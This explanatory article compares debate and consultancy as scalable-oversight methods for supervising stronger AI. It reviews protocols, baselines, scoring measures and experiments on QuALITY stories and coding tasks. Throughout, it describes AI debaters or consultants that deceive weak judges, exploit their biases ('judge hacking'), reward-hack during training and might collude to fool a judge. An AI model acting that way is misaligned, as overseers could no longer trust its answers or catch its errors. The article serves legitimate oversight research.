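# Multi-turn debate versus single-shot consultancy in scalable oversight

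## Debate and consultancy as ways to supervise stronger AI

Debate and consultancy are ways to supervise an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than its supervisor. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer. Debate adds a second system that argues against that answer or for a rival one. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, uses the arguments to decide whether the answer is right. Researchers study both as approaches to scalable oversight, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines as the problem of correctly rewarding behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge.

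*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares older definitions of scalable oversight that emphasize different problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, so the problem is a supervisor's lack of time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, in which case a supervisor with plenty of time could still miss an error.

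The problem matters because developers use judgements to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. A simple program can compute the reward for a sum or a chess game, but not for the quality of a summary or the soundness of a research plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators score or rank outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and supply rewards in bulk. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the annotators with a language model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note weaknesses in both. Human labels are expensive, and annotators usually produce them before training begins, so the labels become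 less suited to the model as it changes. AI labels are cheap but uneven in quality, and a model in training can learn to exploit them.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge may well be weaker than the system it grades. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it a natural development for companies to use one generation of models to judge the next. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for supervising stronger systems. It notes that people can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and can recognise success in others they cannot perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Supervision becomes difficult when an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, even with the full answer in view. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues,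 2023) points out that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

### A program with a hidden bug

Suppose a company wants a program that reads a day's list of meetings and returns the number of rooms needed. A strong model writes one that sorts all the start and end times together, adds one to a counter at each start, subtracts one at each end, and returns the highest count. But when one meeting ends just as another begins, the program wrongly counts the start before the end. For a meeting from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11, it returns two rooms when one is enough. The judge has to decide whether the program is correct, and has not thought of back-to-back meetings.

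In single-shot consultancy, the judge receives the task and the program, perhaps with a short explanation, and then decides whether the program is correct. There are no further speeches, so the judge has to find any bug without help.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a longer exchange. The expert, called the consultant, makes a case, the judge replies with comments or questions, and the two alternate until the judge chooses to stop. Researchers disagree about whether to assign the consultant an answer to defend or let it defend its own. A consultant defending the room program could say that sorting the times is a standard technique and that the program passes the company's sample cases, and both statements might be true. If the judge happened to ask about back-to-back meetings, the consultant could reply that the sorting step handles them, and nobody else would be there to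 contradict it.

Debate adds a critic who has a reason to look for errors. In the proposer-critic form, a proposer, conventionally named Alice, writes the program. The critic, Bob, reads the task and the program and writes a response. The judge reads all three and rules on the program. Bob's strongest move here is to give a counterexample, such as two meetings that run from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11. The judge can check it without understanding the algorithm in general. Tracing the program by hand takes four steps and gives a count of two rooms, when one is plainly enough. In a longer version, Alice answers Bob before the ruling. She might argue that the company needs time to clear a room between meetings, and the judge would then have to check the wording of the task.

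Debate protocols vary between papers. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, each model first reasons in private, unseen by the judge or the opponent. The judge rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct, regardless of how well it was argued, and Bob gets a higher reward when the judge rejects that answer. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, so the critic is more like a second checker than an opponent.

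In two-sided debate, two AI debaters defend different answers. One could argue that the room program works and the other that it fails, or each could defend its own program. Michael and colleagues had both sides write their opening statements simultaneously, so that neither could tailor its opening to the other's. The judge and the two debaters then took turns. In the original 2018 game, two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then alternate short statements up to a limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, but each agent chooses what to argue for. Irving and colleagues counted this choice as a safety feature, because neither agent is told to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments assigned the sides instead, because it is easier to measure how well the judge does when one debater always defends a false answer.

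### Refuting lies and rewarding persuasion

The proposal depends on a premise that Irving and colleagues state informally as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in a debate. They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold only in some settings.

The room program illustrates one reason to find it plausible. The claim that the program is correct covers every possible list of meetings, so a single list on which the program fails is enough to refute it. Another reason is that lies tend to need more lies to support them. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat and points to a small rectangle containing the animal's green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue above and below the rectangle.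 Each new lie has to fit everything already said, and eventually the two disagree about something small enough for the judge to check directly, in this case one pixel.

This narrowing is also supposed to let a weak judge handle a large question. The full case for an answer may branch into far more arguments than anyone could read, but a debate follows one branch, and each side has an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a lay account of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury that knows less than they do. If the premise holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because a capable opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues hoped that this would be true at every Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. They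 based this hope on an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes.

Real judges do make mistakes, and the premise depends on two abilities that the example took for granted. Bob has to be able to find the flaw, and the judge has to be able to recognise a good refutation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, for which the first ability fails. Such an argument contains an error that neither debater can locate with any realistic amount of computation. An honest critic may be quite sure that the argument is wrong and still be unable to show the judge where.

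The opposite worry is that both protocols reward convincing the judge, and truth matters only so far as it helps. Irving and colleagues discussed this objection under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" and did not claim to have resolved it. They considered rewarding both agents for honesty, which would remove the contest, but kept the contest because, without an independent definition of honesty to reward, the agents could settle on a pair of lies that agree with each other. They also pointed to belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, adds that where a judge errs systematically, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,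 but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call the exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking".

A critic can mislead a judge, just as a proposer can. Bob might insist that a correct room program crashes on an empty list, and a judge who can't run the program might believe him. A consultant's misleading claim goes unanswered unless the judge thinks to question it. Debate adds an opponent who can rebut the claim but who may also mislead the judge. We can't tell from the premise alone which effect is larger for a given judge.

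### Accepting an answer and training a model

A judge's verdict has two uses. One is to decide whether to accept a single answer from a finished model, which researchers call inference-time use because the model is running but nobody is changing it. A manager who reads the room program and decides whether to install it is using a verdict this way. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

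The verdict can also serve as a reward when the developer uses debate to train a model to write better programs, including programs that no judge will ever read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that at deployment they keep only Alice's first response and discard the rest. They can tolerate Bob, a critic that behaves like a highly motivated defence attorney and sometimes lies, because Bob's speeches matter only through their effect on what Alice learns to write.

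At inference time, a wrong verdict lets one faulty program through or rejects one good one. During training, the model adapts to the judge over many thousands of verdicts. If the judge tends to pass programs with confident comments, the model learns to write confident comments, and its reward rises while its programs stay the same or get worse. Because of this reward hacking, a judge who did well on the model's outputs before training can do badly on its outputs afterwards.

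Single-shot consultancy is close to what developers already do in training. Elasky and colleagues treat it as the nearest equivalent of plain RLAIF, in which a judge model sees a problem and an answer and returns a grade. A 2026 forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, uses "consultancy" more broadly, for any training that optimises one model against a fixed reward. By that definition, debate training is ordinary reward training with an adversary added. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, there is no documented case of frontier companies using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

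Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method. They called alignment, the task of making an AI system act on human values and preferences, a training-time problem, and noted that after training the agents can simply state their answers and stop. Most experiments before 2026 nevertheless tested debate at inference, usually by prompting existing models to argue and measuring how often the judge was right. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) were exceptions, and trained debaters on questions about a text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) said explicitly that they were using inference as a proxy for training, and thought it sensible to check how debate behaves at inference before training on it.

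Results from prompted models can mislead in either direction about how trained debaters would perform. The theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only to debaters that have converged through training. A prompted model may have had little practice at finding flaws or explaining them to a weaker reader, so a disappointing result may be weak evidence about trained debaters. Prompted models have also had little practice at manipulating the particular judge, so an encouraging result may not last once training begins. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that if debate is used only to check a finished model that is already distrusted, two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge. For that use, they suggest first training the models through debate, then occasionally running full debates during deployment.

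### Judged debate and discussion among models

In AI research, "debate" can also mean multi-agent debate, and findings about one kind are weak evidence about the other. In multi-agent debate, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes it, several models answer the same question independently. Each then reads all the answers, including its own, and can revise its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. There is no judge or assigned critic, and the models need not differ in ability. Because the method aims for a better answer from the group, the natural baseline is a simple vote over independent answers, the comparison *Debate or Vote* (2025) makes.

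Five models discussing the room program in this way might all overlook the case of back-to-back meetings and vote unanimously that the program works. None of them gains anything by dissenting. Judged debate gives one participant a reason to look for the flaw and leaves the decision to a judge who could not have found it alone.

Replacing one expert's answer with a judged debate changes several things at once. The judge may see new evidence, such as passages from a document that only the debaters have read, and hears a critic's objection and possibly further rounds of reply. The result also depends on whether the judge is a person or a weaker model, whether the experimenters select the most persuasive of many sampled arguments, and, if developers train on the verdicts, how they reward each debater. The size of the gain depends on which form of consultancy is the baseline and how researchers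 score the judge's verdicts.

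## What debate is compared with, and how verdicts are scored

The size of debate's advantage depends on what researchers compare it with. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges comprehension questions about stories that only the AI experts could read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, 78% after hearing from a consultant and 60% with no help. Debate therefore led consultancy by 10 percentage points and unaided judgement by 28. When AI models did the judging, the three scores were 76%, 54% and 48%, so debate led consultancy by 22 points, while consultancy was only 6 points better than no help.

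### Baselines for each part of a debate

In direct question answering, the judge answers the question alone. Comparing this with debate measures everything the stronger models contribute, including their answers, their arguments and any evidence they quote. If they have read a document that the judge has not, much of the gain may come from the document. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran two versions in 2024, one that gave the judge the document and one that didn't. On a task like the room program, direct question answering has a different drawback, because the judge has to write a program rather than just assess one. Elasky and colleagues use direct question answering mainly to gauge how hard their tasks are.

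Single-shot consultancy gives the judge the expert's answer and nothing after it. Subtracting its score from debate's score therefore measures the effect of the critic's response and everything that follows. In a February 2026 post, Elasky and Nakasako tested a "no-transcript" condition, which removed every speech and showed the judge only the proposed answer or two rival answers. In nearly every case on coding tasks and visual puzzles, judges were about as accurate without the speeches as with them, or more accurate. Seeing a strong model's answer accounted for all of the improvement over direct question answering. If direct question answering had been the only baseline, researchers could easily have credited that improvement to debate.

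Comparing debate with multi-turn consultancy separates the effect of a critic from the effect of hearing more, but multi-turn consultancy is not always harder to beat than the single-shot form. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), gave mathematics problems to a pair of models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored 0.746 after full debates, 0.682 after multi-turn consultancy and 0.750 after single-shot consultancy. The consultant's extra speeches made the judge worse, so debate was well ahead of the longer consultancy but level with the shorter one.

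Debate also lets the judge hear a case for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes two baselines designed to separate the benefit of hearing both cases from the benefit of rebuttal. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for answer A and another, in a separate session, argues for answer B. The researchers then average the judge's probabilities from the two sessions. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

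Ensembled consultancy averages a judge's verdicts from two consultancies, one for each answer, which can improve accuracy even if the judge believes both consultants. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 80% after hearing the case for it, and gives the wrong answer 60% after hearing the case for that. Scored separately, the judge is right half the time. But the second session leaves 40% for the right answer, so the average is 60% and the judge picks correctly. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, accuracy was 68% with a single consultant, 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Most of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and debate came from hearing both sides. The last two points may not be due to rebuttal alone, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not.

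Elasky and colleagues use "double consultancy" differently, for a setup in which two consultants each produce and defend their own answer and the judge rules on both. They used this to check whether debate wins merely by using more computation. On the coding tasks where they tried it, adding the second consultant brought no reliable gain.

The consultancy baseline can change even when its format stays the same. With one pair of models on coding tasks, Elasky and colleagues measured a 14.0-point lead for debate over multi-turn consultancy. The lead fell to 7.3 points when they simplified the judge's instructions, and to 3.3 when they kept the original instructions but used a stronger judge. Debate's score hardly changed in either case, and the lead shrank because the judge became better at assessing a lone consultant.

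### Who chooses the consultant's answer

A judge who believes every consultant without checking anything scores 50% under assigned consultancy, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Under open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer, the same judge scores 80% if the consultant is right 80% of the time. A debate protocol with 75% accuracy would be 25 points ahead of the first baseline and 5 points behind the second.

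In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but they cautioned that assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They then looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. Those answers were right on 88% of questions with a source document, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. For a fair comparison, they also defined open debate, in which one debater defends its preferred answer and the other must argue against it. In this comparison, judges were more accurate after consultancy than after debate on the questions with a document.

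Judges in open debate were much more likely than judges in consultancy to catch the error when the chosen answer was wrong, but somewhat less likely to accept the answer when it was right. The averages don't show this difference. Kenton and colleagues thought catching errors was perhaps the more important ability for training, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant will reward its mistakes.

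Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use open consultancy as the standard baseline. An untrusted AI allowed to choose its own answer could choose to lie, but Roger thought training could remove the incentive. During training, the AI, acting as the expert, picks a side, justifies it, and receives a higher reward the more confident the judge is in that side. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, an expert seeking reward will argue for the truth even if it would rather deceive. Assigned consultancy also depends on truth being more convincing, because a judge who finds lies as convincing as truths cannot beat chance. After training, the user takes the expert's chosen side as the answer.

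Roger also described cases where open consultancy would beat debate. In one, true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but nobody can predict which individual arguments will convince the judge. A debate between one true argument and one false one is then close to a coin toss, while an open consultant does best by always arguing for the true side. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before choosing a side, whereas an assigned debater might find that the calculation supports the other side. Roger gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would outperform both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY, the story questions that Khan, Hughes and colleagues used.

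Khan objected in a comment that how convincing an argument is depends on whether the judge also hears the other side. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or a plausible argument that it is irrational, after hearing either one alone, but would have to choose after hearing both. Truth could then have an advantage in debate but not in consultancy, and Roger's condition would fail where the gap in expertise is largest. Roger agreed that with very smart AIs, open consultancy would probably do worse than debate, but thought it was unclear when and on which tasks this would start to matter.

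Another commenter on Roger's post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, defended the even split. The commenter argued that if a model is right 90% of the time, a user can be right just as often by deferring to it without supervision, which leaves little room to detect whether a protocol gives the judge useful information. The commenter added that a model trained through debate would also choose its answers, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. For anyone deciding how to use an untrusted expert, Roger still wanted debate compared with the best available alternative.

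The disagreement returned in 2026, when Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy and let their critic agree with the proposer. Julian Michael, a co-author of earlier debate experiments, commented on their post that open consultancy seemed more realistic in some ways, but that oversight researchers need to test the adversarial setting. He called their debate format "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test competitive versions in training as well.

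Michael's point is strong when the worry is deliberate deception. With an open consultant built from a mostly honest model, researchers can study how a judge handles honest mistakes, but they learn little about how the judge would handle a skilled liar. But assigning a model the wrong answer does not necessarily produce a skilled liar. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which people who could not program judged AI arguments about code. The researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

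### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) reject judge accuracy as the way to compare protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer on questions they can solve, so OpenTrust would produce more accurate verdicts than real oversight by a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. Assigned consultancy avoids this problem, but if debate beats it, researchers have learned little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

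They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. For the gullible judge above, they are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score difference is about 0.29. Under assigned consultancy, this judge is right half the time, the same as a judge who believes everything. But an AI facing the gullible judge does better by telling the truth, while an AI facing a judge who believes everything has a score difference of zero and gains nothing from honesty.

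When identical models debate simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The new measure is then equivalent to a measure of judge accuracy. This equivalence does not hold for consultancy, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider the usual comparison between debate and consultancy unsound.

A small demonstration tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the stronger models. Debate produced the largest advantage for truth. Rewarding agreement with the judge's unaided opinion did better than consultancy in which the judge could ask questions. A single argument with no follow-up also did better than that consultancy, but no better than rewarding agreement with the unaided opinion. Like assigned consultancy, the demonstration relied on models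 lying convincingly when told to.

### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It works well when half the answers are wrong, as in assigned consultancy. In open formats, the proposer is often right more than half the time, so a judge can score well by approving everything. Suppose two judges each review 100 versions of the room program, of which 80 work and 20 do not. One accepts them all and is right 80% of the time. The other tests each program, accepts 68 of the working ones and 8 of the faulty ones, and is also right 80% of the time.

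| Measure | Accepts everything | Tests the programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72.5% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.45 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues regard these errors as the most damaging in training, because rewarding a faulty answer teaches the model that faulty reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. The rate can also reveal a problem that overall accuracy hides. In one coding experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, in which the judge saw two solutions, the false positive rate was 30% without speeches, 39% with two consultants and 90% after a debate.

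Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. For the judge that tests the programs, these shares are 85% and 60%, so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. Youden's J is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, here 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures rank judges identically. A judge that guesses at random has an expected J of 0, whatever share of answers it accepts.

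F1 is harder to interpret. The F1 for right answers is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by that same doubled number plus the judge's errors of both kinds. The judge who tests the programs makes 68 correct acceptances and 20 errors, so the score is 136/156, or 0.87. The F1 for wrong answers uses correct rejections instead, and this judge's 12 give 24/44, or 0.55. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge who never rejects anything gets zero for wrong answers, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5.

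Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because judges tend to agree with a lone consultant. Their example was Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6's answers to visual puzzles, 60.8% of which were right. A judge who always agreed would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Their reply described the real judge as behaving this way, but their own results give it a macro-F1 of 0.615 under multi-turn consultancy, so it must have rejected some answers.

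Michael suspected that macro-F1 had tilted the comparison towards debate. If half of 100 answers are right and a judge randomly guesses "correct" half the time, the F1 scores for right and wrong answers are both 0.50, and so is their average, macro-F1. If the judge guesses "correct" 90% of the time, the F1 for right answers is 90/140, or 0.64, and for wrong answers it is 10/60, or 0.17, so macro-F1 falls to about 0.40. (Michael's comment gave 0.18 for this guesser, which is too low for macro-F1.) Both judges have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but the first scores 10 points higher on macro-F1 because its verdicts are more evenly split. A critic could therefore improve macro-F1 by making judges disagree more often, even if they were no better at knowing when to disagree.

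Elasky and colleagues accepted that this could happen and tested whether it had. On coding tasks with two Qwen models, the judge agreed with the proposer 79.0% of the time in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. They calculated that random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about one point, but the actual gap was 14 points. They had reported a benefit from debate in five of the eight combinations of models and task type, and debate also had a statistically significant lead in Youden's J in all five.

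The benefit also appeared in the same five combinations under plain accuracy, so only its size depends on the measure. In the Qwen coding experiment, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. Most of the proposer's answers were right, so catching a much larger share of the wrong ones had a limited effect on overall accuracy.

Macro-F1 also changes with the share of right answers, even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. If only 5 of the 100 room programs were wrong, and the testing judge accepted right and wrong programs at the same rates, its macro-F1 would drop from 0.71 to 0.59, while Youden's J would stay at 0.45. This matters less when Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, because they hold the proposer's answers fixed, but it makes macro-F1 unreliable for comparing tasks of different difficulty.

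*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer Youden's J: a low J makes real improvements hard to see. Suppose one model's programs are right 80% of the time and another's 60%. The testing judge would accept 76% of the first model's programs and 67% of the second's, so the true difference of 20 points shrinks to 9, which is 20 multiplied by J. In 100,000 simulated tests of choosing one of three judges to rank a set of models, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy. For their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also takes both kinds of error into account.

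### Better verdicts and better answers

All these measures describe the judge's verdicts, but the aim of training is better answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, therefore focuses on proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are right. Proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy stays the same. An imperfect judge that favours right answers on average can still help a model improve.

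A judge who accepts 85% of right programs and 40% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 72.5% if the model is right half the time. Of every 100 programs, the judge accepts 62.5 on average, and 42.5 of those are right. Keeping only the accepted programs therefore raises the share of right ones from 50% to 68%, with no improvement in the judge. If the model improves until 80% of its programs are right, the judge's accuracy rises to 80%, although the judge is no better at telling right programs from wrong ones.

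The model's answers can also improve while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training made the proposer more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Arcadia Alignment also observed reward hacking. On ten programming questions, the researchers sampled many solutions and favoured those the judge scored highest. Without a critic, stronger selection increased the proposer's win rate but made the chosen solutions less accurate.

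## When the judge cannot see the evidence, and when it can

In the early experiments in which debate beat consultancy, the debaters had read a short story and the judge had not. The judge had to answer a question about the story from the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. Michael (2024) explains this artificial set-up in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers want to know whether debate would help people supervise systems that outperform every human expert, but nobody could mark the answers in such a test. They instead use a method called sandwiching, in which they take a non-expert as the judge and see whether debate brings that judge up to the level of an existing expert. A story suits this method because anyone who reads it becomes an expert and anyone who hasn't can be the judge.

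However, a judge who hasn't read the hidden story may need only the right passage to get the answer, whereas a manager assessing the room program can see all of it and needs help noticing what is wrong. If debate mainly helps judges find relevant passages, its success on stories is weak evidence that it will work on code, mathematics or other tasks where the judge can see everything and still be fooled.

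### Debates about an unread story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used the part based on old science fiction stories, which averaged 27,700 characters. General knowledge was almost no help with invented plots, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle, since a debater could win those with a single quotation. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often named as the best decoy.

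In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could tell real lines from invented ones. Two debaters could together reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. A consultant had twice a single debater's allowance, so the maximum amount of text per round was the same in both formats. After each round, the judge either gave a final verdict or took a small scoring penalty to continue. Without the penalty, a judge could have continued until the experts had quoted most of the story.

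A genuine quotation can still mislead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used the same basic design in 2024, includes a story whose narrator suspects that a man named Gorb is posing as an alien to get a job. The narrator says, "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." A debater who wanted to show that the narrator admires Gorb could quote only the second half of that sentence, and the software would mark it as genuine. An opponent who has read the story can supply the first half. In consultancy there is no opponent, so the judge has to think to ask for the surrounding text.

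Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debating team, served as both experts and judges in the 2023 experiment. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after human consultancy. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for who was judging). It was based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, with about 25 wrong verdicts in each group. The comparison was also imperfect because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, by which time the mix of participants had changed.

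When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared. The judges, who were still people, were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong one, but in only 74% of those where it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie, but when they find no lie, they can't be sure that there isn't one. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. A pair of GPT-4 debaters quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for a pair of people, and 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted. The lack of an advantage may therefore be due more to the limits of a 2023 model than to debate.

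Human consultants were much better at deception, and those defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, largely by controlling what the judge saw. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. If the judge asked for passages supporting the other answer, the consultant could reply that the story contained none, and an honest consultant might have said the same. Judges learned to ask for longer versions of particular quotations, or for random lines from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. Consultants learned to look cooperative when a judge became suspicious.

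Judges saw more of the story in consultancy than in debate (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%) because human consultants quoted more new material per round than a pair of debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer. Judges still did worse in consultancy because a dishonest consultant had chosen the passages. In debate, an opponent had a reason to quote what the other side left out. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed or misused important evidence.

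Hiding the story completely may also have mattered. In earlier QuALITY experiments by Parrish and colleagues, including *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges could skim the text for 90 seconds, and debate brought no significant improvement. Michael and colleagues thought that those judges might have paid little attention to the debaters' arguments because they learned more from skimming.

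### Stronger AI debaters

By 2024, better models and more careful prompting had produced AI debaters that could do what GPT-4 had not. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the expert, generating 16 versions of each speech and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with a 900-word limit on the experts' speeches. A program checked each quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Their results are in the table, listed below those from 2023.

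| Year | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No expert |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The evidence for the 10-point lead with human judges was firmer this time, with 953 verdicts from 21 judges, though on only 47 questions. The lead was clearly significant when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and marginally significant when they could question the experts (p = 0.048).

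Debate's 22-point lead with model judges is harder to interpret. According to Michael, the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Given its 54% accuracy, it accepted roughly 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Much of the lead therefore comes from the judge barely being able to tell right answers from wrong ones in consultancy. The 10-point lead with human judges better indicates how much an opponent helps a judge who is at least somewhat sceptical.

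Khan and colleagues also gave a model judge the whole story, and it answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Debate had closed about three-fifths of the gap between the accuracy of unaided judges and that figure. Their study of human judges' mistakes closely resembled the one from 2023. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained a line that would have settled the question.

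### Tasks with nothing to hide

Khan and colleagues had also tried debate without a hidden text. On nine of ten public benchmarks, debate with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge did worse than a single model answering directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Claude 2, a weaker judge, scored no better on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, after reading debates between GPT-4 models than it did alone.

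Khan and colleagues offered two explanations that apply generally to tasks where the judge can see the evidence. A judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore them and rely on its own knowledge, and a weaker judge may not reason well enough to use what they say. A third problem in the experiments was that developers had trained these models to be honest, and a model assigned a false answer to a factual or mathematical question often conceded. A wrong reading of a long story was easier to defend because some passage usually seemed to support it. For these reasons, Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY to other researchers as a good test of debate with the models then available.

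Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that experiments should not rely only on a gap in access to documents, because future AI systems will also differ from their supervisors in reasoning, knowledge and creativity. They therefore ran debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues repeated the objection to relying on document access in 2026.

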